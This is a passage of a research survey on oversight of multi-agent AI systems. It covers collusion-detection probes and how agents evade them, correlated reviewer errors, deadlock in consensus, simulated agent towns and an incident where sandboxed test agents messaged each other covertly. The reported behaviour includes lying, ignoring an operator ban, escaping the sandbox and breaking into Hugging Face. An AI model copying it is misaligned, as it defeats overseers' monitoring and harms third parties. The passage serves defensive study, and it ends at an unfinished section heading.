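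**The probe detects the instruction to collude.** In earlier tests, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

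The best probe separated the two groups mostly by what was in their prompts. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also flagged 59% of the episodes in which agents had the instruction but never acted on it.

**The public messages may contain little evidence of collusion.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so outperforming a text monitor on these attempts doesn't show that the text monitor is bad at analyzing messages. Most of these attempts were also harmless, since the published shares imply that about 14% succeeded, compared with about 78% when a colluder did argue for the option.

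Mohsin and Rahman treat the detection rate of their classifier of stated positions as the highest that any monitor reading the public record could reach. That seems too strong, because three other text monitors in the table caught two to five times as many attempts. Tone and word choice evidently contain information that stated positions don't. But even the best text monitor missed three quarters of the attempts.

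In a second task, which is closer to role separation, a review board decides whether to accept a code change with a hidden flaw, and the colluders try to get it approved. The best probe caught 87% of these attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. Removing the instruction reduced its AUROC from 1.00 to 0.75, so it kept more of its signal than in the committee task but still depended heavily on the instruction.

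### How useful the alarms would be

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations reveal a decision to collude by giving agents identical prompts and letting each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers after they removed the instruction (AUROC 0.73), which suggests that activations contain some information about the decision. But when used to flag collusion, the probe detected only 45% of attempts, and giving it more examples didn't help.

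Even at a 1% false-positive rate, false alarms can outnumber correct ones if collusion is rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 committees collude. The best probe would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag about 100 honest committees, so only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. For the probe trained on choices, the share would be about 18%. A company could use either probe to choose which cases to review, but shouldn't penalise agents based on an alarm alone.

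Detecting an instruction can still be useful if the company doesn't know it is there, such as when an attacker has hidden it in an invoice. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal directly into some agents, with no instruction in the prompt. The best probe almost always scored these agents higher than honest ones (AUROC 0.995), but with its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The probe trained on choices flagged no honest groups but caught only 14% of the colluding ones. Both probes would need new thresholds before a company could rely on them to detect collusion that was trained into agents.

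Agents that know about a monitor are harder to catch. With the threshold unchanged, one version of the best probe caught 87% of attempts normally, 71% when the agents knew that a monitor was watching, and 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents only followed a prompt, so agents trained to defeat the probe might evade it more often.

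All of this requires access to activations, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have. But the company controls the prompts and can log every channel between its agents, which could be enough to detect the kind of collusion in Shi, Zhang and Yang's reviewing game, which developed without any secret instruction. On episodes from that game, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while a simple classifier of the words in the messages reached 0.89, because the agents discussed their shortcut openly.

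## Experiments on reviewers' errors and on failure to agree

A second reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses and the two can reach a decision. Researchers have tested both conditions with agents that have no reason to collude, mostly using exam questions and simple games.

### Separately written programs that failed together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Their calculations relied on the versions failing independently, as do simple calculations about several reviewers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately but from the same specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides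 from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two of them failed, roughly ten times as many as if their errors had been independent. The extra versions had some value, but much less than had been calculated.

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. The same is true of invoices. Suppose 10% of fraudulent invoices are hard to spot, and a reviewer misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest, which makes 10% overall. Two reviewers whose errors are otherwise unrelated will both miss

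0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8% of fraudulent invoices, instead of the 1% that independence would give. Using models from different developers may remove errors that come from shared training, but it doesn't make the hard invoices any easier.

### How often language models make the same mistake

A common way to measure shared errors in language models is to take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that guess among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time.

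*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this measure to 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Models agreed substantially when both were wrong, and more so when they shared characteristics. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated link, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Both pairs are extreme, but the second shows that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

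More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error, and this will happen more often with accurate models.

Large groups of models share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. Even if every model failed 70% of the questions, independent errors would make all 37 fail the same question only about once in 540,000 questions. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options for each question, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models picked the same wrong option.

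Those models are now old, but the pattern also appears in an October 2026 test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

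At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the majority outvoted a correct model. A veto would let that model block the wrong answer, but would also let any mistaken model block a right one.

### What a second reviewer is still worth

Agreement on wrong answers is an imperfect guide for the payment company. When agent B can only approve or veto, its only possible error on a bad transfer is to approve it, so the company needs to know how often A and B are wrong about the same transfer.

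A chance-adjusted measure handles this better. It compares how often two reviewers are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracy. The result, κ, is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer misses a share e of bad transfers, then both miss

e² + κe(1 − e),

and the second reviewer catches a share (1 − e)(1 − κ) of what the first one misses. With e at 10%:

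| κ | Bad transfers that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

In the example of the hard invoices, κ is 0.64, although the two reviewers have nothing in common except the invoices.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed measure of this kind, which also takes into account the probability a model gives each option. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for differences in ability. So if B resembles A, it may overlook A's mistakes and rate A's work too highly, without any coordination between them.

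All of these studies give every model the same information. The company can do better by giving B purchase records that A never saw, because a mismatch in the records may be obvious to B even if B would have misread the invoice the same way A did.

### Agreeing on a number

Reviewers that make different mistakes must still reach a decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether agents can agree when they have no stake in the outcome. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on any one of these numbers. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

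A group can fail by stopping while its members hold different numbers, or a number that nobody started with. This is a failure of validity, a safety property. A group can also fail by running out of time, which is a failure of liveness.

Without any disruptive agents, the groups reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of runs. Most of the other runs ended in timeouts.

| Condition, without disruptive agents | Valid agreement |
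| --- | --- |
| Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | 15.8% |
| Larger model (Qwen3-14B) | 67.4% |
| Larger model, prompt warns of possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Larger model, no warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The warning made agreement less likely even though there were no saboteurs. Similarly, telling B that A may be malicious could make B review more carefully but lead to fewer decisions.

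Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs, agents instructed to prevent agreement, to a group of eight honest agents. Even one saboteur made the success rate collapse, but groups rarely stopped on an invalid number. The voting rule alone doesn't explain the collapse with one saboteur, because six votes are enough to stop a group of nine and the eight honest agents can supply them. The saboteur has to keep the honest agents from settling on the same number. With four saboteurs, all eight honest agents must vote to stop.

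The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson doesn't explain the failures either, because every message in this game arrives on time. An undisturbed group would agree almost immediately if all the agents adopted the lowest number announced in the first round. Designers should therefore leave this kind of agreement to ordinary software where they can, as the payment company already does.

Both models are small, and the larger one did much better, so stronger models may fail less often. But no agent in the game had a stake in which number was chosen, and agreement would presumably be harder among reviewers that disagree about whether an invoice is genuine.

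### Five philosophers and five forks

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is the standard illustration of deadlock. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, each holds one fork and waits for the one their neighbour holds. This is the circular wait that Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani described.

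*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has language models play the philosophers in the dining philosophers problem. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent can take the fork on its left or right, put down what it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats, and the software then returns them. An episode counts as deadlocked if all the forks are taken at some point and nobody can eat, or if time runs out before everybody has had enough meals.

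When five copies of a model acted simultaneously without talking, they deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their moves at random deadlocked in only 13%, but they did worse overall than the Claude agents, eating 0.30 meals per step as a group compared with 0.46. Copies of one model with the same prompt deadlock more often because they tend to reach for their forks in the same way at the same time, which random agents rarely do. The similarity that leads reviewers to share errors can also lead them to block each other.

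Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the game for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate:

| Change | Episodes with deadlock |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90% |
| Prompt leaves out the goal | 100% |
| Agents remember the last three steps | 85% |
| Agents remember the last five steps | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
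| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% |
| Instruction to take forks in a fixed order | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The fixed order is an instruction for even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. An even-numbered agent and its odd-numbered neighbour then reach for the same fork, and the one that doesn't get it waits without holding any, so the agents can't all hold one fork while waiting for another. Among the groups of five, this instruction also produced the most meals, 0.73 per step, compared with 0.56 for three rounds of messages and 0.28 for occasional waiting. It adds no model calls, while three rounds of messages took four to five times as many. One round of messages probably failed because the agents could announce their plans but couldn't then revise them.

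The instructions were only stated rules, and such rules failed badly in several earlier experiments. They presumably worked here because no agent gained anything by breaking them. Each condition had only 20 or 30 episodes, so 0% in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested the instructions on only one model, and the same remedy may not suit every model. Making the agents act one at a time eliminated deadlock in Gemini, Llama and GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of episodes. In those episodes, its agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting and ran out of time.

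Larger groups did better here but worse in the number game, because the philosophers deadlock only if every agent is stuck at once, while the number game succeeds only if every agent settles on the same number. Both outcomes become less likely as the group grows. A payment that needs everyone's approval is more like the number game.

### Agreement that does not last

A group of agents can also stop too early, on a majority answer that later loses its support. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues' Aegean protocol stops only when enough agents (by default two out of three) have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds (by default two). For example, if the majority answer changes from 17 to 13, the count restarts at one, and 13 must keep its majority for another round.

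On school-level mathematics problems, three agents that stopped at their first agreement were right 85% of the time. Requiring the agreement to last two rounds raised this to about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy further. On much harder olympiad problems, groups of five agents were right about 43% of the time when three had to agree. Requiring four or all five to agree made them up to 26% slower and no more accurate.

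The rule removes agreements that agents would abandon after more reasoning, but it can't remove a mistake that they all keep making. This may be why the stricter thresholds didn't help on the olympiad problems. The rule also needs a limit on the number of rounds (five by default), because agents that keep changing their answers would never satisfy it.

### Counting the ways debates go wrong

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates that end with a wrong answer. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial and coding problems, typically with groups of three, five or seven agents. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. A language model then gave each one or more labels for what had gone wrong.

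It found premature consensus, in which agents converge without independently checking the answer, in 1,913 of the failed debates (60%). It found oscillating consensus, in which the group keeps switching or splitting between answers, in 834 of them (26%).

But most debates had a limit of five rounds, after which a moderator chose an answer if the agents hadn't agreed. The counts therefore don't measure how often agents would have failed to finish without the limit.

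Hindsight may also have influenced the label of premature consensus, because the procedure for labelling failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones, which the model labelled without being shown the outcome. On the same datasets, premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. In a separate set of 304 debates, however, a model labelled every debate without being shown the outcome, and each debate with a wrong answer was matched with one that reached the right answer to the same question. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of these debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. Much of the original difference may therefore come from hindsight or from the difficulty of the questions.

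Tracking the agents' answers avoids this problem. The initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and the group reached the right answer in about a third of those. When the initial majority was right, the group ended up wrong about one time in eleven. Debate therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong, but the group usually kept the initial majority's answer.

Agents that were right but in the minority did worse in larger groups. The group overrode a correct minority in 11% of debates with three agents and 18% with seven. The share in which a correct minority persuaded a wrong majority fell from 8% to 2.5%. The larger groups also included additional models, so size may not be the only cause.

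Changing the group's structure had little effect on how often it failed. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and adding a supervisor reduced oscillation without producing more right answers. Giving agents access to relevant documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions. If this carries over to the payment company, access to the delivery records would improve B's reviews more than adding a third reviewer would.

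### A committee with incompatible standards

Agents in a debate can usually change their answers, but reviewers may have instructions that no proposal can satisfy. Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, built a committee of such reviewers while studying how to waste the computing budgets of automated scammers. Its three members all had to agree. A formalist accepted only a mathematical derivation, an engineer demanded working code, and a sceptic looked for an unresolved assumption and rejected early agreement.

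The committee had not agreed after 50 rounds and 150 model calls, when the researchers stopped the run. The sceptic was still objecting in the last round. This was a livelock, since every member kept replying. The run used about 304,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. When Xing and colleagues gave the three members compatible standards, the committee agreed in one round and used about 1% as many tokens.

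Both results follow largely from the instructions. A sceptic whose job is to find another objection leaves the committee with nothing it can adopt, which is an empty winset in Tsebelis's theory. The second committee's members had instructions to accept their joint output. Their task was also connected to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, so approval after one round is hardly a sign of careful review. The experiment used one small model and one task, but it shows how much a committee's standards for approval can matter, since changing them turned a group that never finished into one that approved immediately.

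### Passing too easily or never finishing

The rule for ending the discussion largely determines which failure appears. If a majority or a moderator can end it, as in most of the debates that Pitre and colleagues collected, the group reaches an answer, and errors result in wrong answers. Errors waste time instead when the rule requires near-unanimity with no fallback, as in the number game and the committee of three.

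The payment company has features of both. Bad transfers are more likely to pass if its reviewers resemble each other, and reviews are more likely to never finish if the reviewers have different standards.

None of these experiments tests veto holders directly. The exam studies compare models that never review each other's work, the agents in the number game have no opinion to defend, and the agents in the dining philosophers problem compete for forks without judging anything. The critics in Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' study can veto drafts, but nobody checked whether the rejected drafts were wrong.

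A direct test would give one, two or three agents a veto over a stream of transfers that the researchers know to be good or bad. It would compare copies of one model with different models, and shared records with separate ones. It would need to count bad transfers that passed, good ones that were vetoed and cases that reached the deadline, because a reviewer can improve any of these figures by worsening another.

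## Long simulations of agent groups with rules and votes

Most experiments on reviewing and voting last a few rounds and keep the same agents and rules throughout. The payment company can't assume that either will stay the same, because over eight months a manager may replace B, shorten its instructions or let the agents amend their own procedures. Long simulations can include such changes, and they run long enough for rare failures to appear. An agent that breaks a rule in one action out of 1,000 will pass a test of 100 actions about 90% of the time. Ten such agents taking 4,000 actions each will break the rule about 40 times in total, and the other agents may react to each breach.

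### A town that ten agents govern

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents lived for up to 15 days. Each agent had long-term memory, a diary and access to more than 120 tools. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by persuading the others to vote for their achievements.

Any agent could propose changing the town's constitution, transferring credits, or creating or deleting an agent. A proposal passed if 70% of the agents supported it.

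Each agent also had a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, but the role was only text in its prompt. All the agents had the same tools, so even the mediator could punch people and burn down buildings. The only enforced separation was in how proposals took effect. Residents voted, and an administrator agent outside the town carried out whatever passed. New tools also needed approval from a code-reviewing agent, but only two reached that stage, too few to show how well the review worked.

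The prompt partly undermined the stated bans on theft, violence and arson. It called physical violence criminal but also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", which agents needed. The mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict". The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model handles contradictory instructions, as the collusion rates did in Shi, Zhang and Yang's reviewing game.

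### How the towns ended

Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, gives the crime counts for the single-model towns:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Researchers' label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Stable deliberative governance |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Shared hallucination with sustained conflict |
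| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Dysfunction without governance |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | High-complexity mixed dynamics |

"Shared hallucination" refers to the Gemini agents keeping up elaborate stories that didn't match the state of their world. The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they never voted, and they died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive.

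The labels don't fit the researchers' own definitions very well. "Dysfunction without governance" is defined for a town whose population is intact, so it can't apply to one where every agent died. No town ended up intact but ungoverned. "Collapse" means that fewer than half of the agents are still operating, so the GPT-5-mini and mixed towns collapsed as well as the Grok one, making three of the five.

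The Claude town's label may also be too generous. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues' scorecard treats anything above 85% as a sign that voting is a formality. The agents may have agreed for good reasons, or they may have stopped examining proposals. The voting procedure could also have inflated the figure. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had backed it, so an agent that meant to vote against it later may never have had the chance. Planting a few harmful proposals would have shown whether the agents were examining them.

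The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, an agent claimed to have no credits and asked for help when the town's ledger showed that it had some. There were 7 such messages in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. Akkil and colleagues counted each message separately, and the 18 came from only a handful of episodes, so the ranking is weak evidence that Claude agents lie more. But the lies do show that counting forbidden actions can miss misconduct that takes place entirely in conversation.

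Attempts to corrupt the votes mostly failed. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but only two completed deals are confirmed in the records from all the towns. In one, agents traded votes without payment, and in the other, the recipient returned the money. Similarly, in the ticket task in Nakamura and colleagues' study, agents' messages looked more collusive than their choices.

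### How deaths change a voting rule

A threshold of 70% sounds like a fixed rule, but the power it gives each agent depends on how many agents are alive. If only survivors count, the numbers are:

| Agents alive | Votes needed to pass | Votes that can block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

When only three agents survive, as in the mixed town, a 70% threshold requires all three votes, so each agent has a veto even though nobody has amended the constitution. If the threshold counted all ten original agents, no proposal could pass after the fourth death. The payment company would also have to choose between counting current and original members if it required approval from "70% of reviewers" and then retired some of them.

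The three survivors of the mixed town tried to add a fourth member. Two of the agents wrote in a welcome letter that the newcomer would make the group more tolerant of faults. The Town Hall's records listed the proposal to create the new agent as implemented, and the survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, but it never appeared. Nobody had checked the record against what had actually happened. The payment company would make the same mistake if it trusted C's report of a transfer without looking at the bank statement.

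### Do agents adopt their neighbours' behaviour?

Akkil and colleagues argue that the mixed town changed how its agents behaved, an effect they call normative drift. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. For Gemini agents the rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and for Claude agents it rose from zero to 0.04%.

The Claude figure comes from three acts by a single agent, Kade, who threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. The Claude-only town had no arsonist to retaliate against, so the difference may reflect provocation rather than new norms. Grok's rate fell much more, but that comparison is between four violent days in one town and a longer run in another.

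Agents running the same model also behaved very differently. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, while the third Gemini agent committed 3. Replacing B with another copy of the same model could therefore change how the payment company's review works if the new copy has a different role description or different experiences.

### A forged memo and an ignored ban

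In September 2026, Emergence AI, the company behind the simulation, published results from a successor, Emergence World 2. According to Inc. Russia, it had eight towns of ten agents each, seven each running on a single model and one on a mix. The models were newer, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok town, now running Grok 4.3, again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy.

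The researchers also staged attacks and false alarms. On day 10, they showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, claiming that humans were preparing a law that would shut their world down. No town checked the claim before its agents started to act on it:

- The Gemini agents passed a "legacy preservation" act within 78 minutes. Over the next five days they adopted several more constitutional amendments, one of which abolished the central bank.
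- Some DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate.
- The Claude agents published a correction only after two days.

A supermajority offers little protection against this kind of shared error, because all the voters saw the same false message. A compulsory delay between the vote and the amendment taking effect might work better. Three hours would be enough for a correction as fast as DeepSeek's, but one as slow as Claude's would need at least two days.

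The agents in the Claude town also appeared to collude against the operators. They decided that their economy needed contact with people outside the simulation, so they divided up the work, opened public channels and received replies from four people. They continued through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt, and stopped only when the researchers closed off the means of contact. The agents then took a collective vow of silence, and their messages to each other fell by about 81%.

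This fits the earlier evidence that enforced rules hold better than stated ones. However, blocking the forbidden goal also stopped much of the group's other communication, a side effect that would not show up in shorter experiments. If agents build their work around a goal that the company later removes, the company may need to give them a new goal as well as block the old one.

The agents' messages also became harder for people to follow. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a report in the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, says that the GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while the Gemini agents became wordy and full of jargon. Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, takes this as evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Agents that keep reading each other's messages could also develop a shorthand without intending to hide anything. Either way, monitoring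 the messages would become less useful over time.

### How far to trust the two studies

Emergence has a commercial interest in the results. The company builds agents for businesses, and Nitta used the first study to argue for adding formally verified safety layers to such systems, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. The findings may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want independent replications.

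Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each configuration several times and that the broad outcome was consistent. But they show only one representative run per town and don't report how many runs they did or how much the results varied. They released the prompts and logs, so outsiders can check the counts of crimes and votes in the published runs. Press coverage of the successor mostly repeats the company's account. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, hedges by writing that the results "purport to show" how agents react to unexpected events.

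The failure of the Grok towns is probably the most convincing result, because it happened with two versions of the model. But both towns ran in the same company's simulation, and they might have survived with a different energy system.

### Historical governments as agent structures

Emergence World varied the model and kept the rules the same. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, did the reverse as well, by running the same three models under seven structures based on historical governments. They also tested each model as a single agent. The table shows the average scores on PinchBench, a set of 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars:

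| Structure | How it works | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Qin-Han China | A chain of specialists, plus a monitor | 79.5% | 30.2% | 65.3% |
| Soviet party-state | A chain of specialists | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |
| Mongol Empire | A longer chain | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Tang China | One reviewer can return a plan for revision | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
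| United States | Five reviewers can each stop the task | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Edo Japan | Several agents work in parallel | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Athens | Seven agents vote by majority | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

For each model, the best and worst structures were 57 to 61 points apart. Fei and colleagues conclude that structure is one of the main determinants of performance. But no structure did well with all three models. Tang China, for example, was the best for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini.

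The model alone accounts for about 51% of the variation in these scores, and the structure alone for only about 12%. The other 37% comes from particular combinations of model and structure, or from chance. Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so these two sources can't be separated.

On ClaweBench, a second set of 104 longer tasks, the choice of model accounted for about 94% of the variation and the structure for 5%. The best and worst structures were only 8 to 12 points apart. All three simple chains beat the single agent with every model, while the structures with reviewers gave mixed results. Dividing the work therefore seems to have helped a little, but there is no sign that adding vetoes helped further.

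Tang China's structure is the closest to the payment company's. With Kimi, it produced a clear livelock. The reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 short tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. The structure scored the same as Kimi working alone but used about 22 times as many tokens. The American structure avoided such loops because a rejection ended the task, but it lost any work the reviewers rejected.

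The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure, because the arrangements also differed in their number of agents, their prompts and whether they had a monitor. Athens, for example, gave its voters different political biases. More importantly, the benchmarks reward finishing the task and don't include forbidden actions that a reviewer ought to stop, so they measure how much vetoes hinder the work but little of their benefit. Each task also started afresh, so no structure had time to weaken.

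### Deception and drift over a longer run

*LH-Deception* (2026) simulates a long series of connected tasks in which a performer agent does the work and a supervisor agent assesses it, continually updating how much it trusts the performer. A separate auditor then reads the whole record to look for deception. Across 11 models, deception depended heavily on the model and rose when events put the performer under pressure. The supervisor's trust fell as deception increased.

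This is mildly encouraging, because a supervisor that had stopped paying attention would presumably not lose trust. But trust may also fall because the work is bad, even if the performer was honest about it, and a distrustful supervisor doesn't necessarily reject more work. The auditor's verdicts also need checking against facts. In Emergence World's mixed town, a language model flagged 28 messages as deceptive, but the records confirmed only 12.

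*Agent Drift* (January 2026) addresses stability more directly. It describes how agents might gradually depart from their original purpose, stop coordinating or adopt unintended strategies, and it projects large losses of accuracy if nobody intervenes. These projections come from simulation and theoretical modelling, not measurements of deployed systems, so they depend on the assumptions made about drift. For example, assuming that B's detection rate falls by 1% every week gives a loss of about 41% after a year, however B would really have behaved. The paper's categories may be useful for deciding what to monitor, but its numbers shouldn't be used to predict how quickly a real system will degrade.

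### Measuring the stability of separated roles

Survival, crime and voting figures describe the health of a group, but a group can be healthy without any division of roles. The Claude town kept all ten agents alive while giving every one of them the same tools. To find out whether its own arrangement was stable, the payment company would need to track at least three things from the first week to the last:

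- the smallest group of agents that can make a payment, which AuthorityLens can measure;
- the share of planted bad invoices that B catches;
- the share of good invoices that get a decision before the deadline.

The first would show an amendment that let C pay alone, the second a review that had become a formality, and the third a deadlock or livelock. The company would also have to replace some agents and change some rules during the run, since a division of roles that lasts only while nothing changes isn't evidence of much stability.

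None of these studies compares separated and unseparated roles over a long run with the same model. Fei and colleagues include a single agent for comparison, but only on separate tasks. Emergence World runs for weeks but does not restrict agents' actions by role. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a town stays orderly because of role separation, its model, its rules or luck.

Such a comparison would also need many more runs. If 60% of groups with shared powers collapsed and 20% of those with separated roles did, researchers would need about 23 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Emergence World 2 used nearly 50 billion tokens for eight towns, or about 6 billion per town. At that rate, the 46 runs would use close to 290 billion tokens, although smaller groups doing simpler work could use far fewer.

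## Incidents and case studies of large agent groups

The simulated towns had ten agents each, but two other cases involved much larger groups. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 1,200 agents formed a group that nobody had planned. They exchanged messages, divided up work and invented their own vetoes, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. In September, Google DeepMind published a study in which 100 agents working on mathematics split into cheaters and whistleblowers. Neither company had set out to study collusion, so these cases show how agents behaved when researchers hadn't designed the situation to produce it.

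### How isolated agents found each other

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and prove it by retrieving a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending to keep them from reaching each other or the internet. But according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. They found that they could leave messages for each other there, and they later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

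The failure was in the isolation of agents from one another, not in a division of roles, since no agent had the job of reviewing another. The package service was the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about. The isolation was an enforced rule, and enforced rules held up better than stated ones in most of the experiments, but they still have to cover every route, and this one left a route open.

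The test also didn't include the reviewer that OpenAI offers in its coding product, a second model that checks actions needing extra permissions before they run. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on recordings of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. This result is preliminary, and the recorded agents weren't trying to get past a reviewer. They probably would have tried if there had been one, given how much effort they put into fooling a grader.

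### Warnings before the break-in

The agents had been leaving each other notes since May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

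OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to them on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were.

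In June, the test continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous. OpenAI has since reversed this default for its most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

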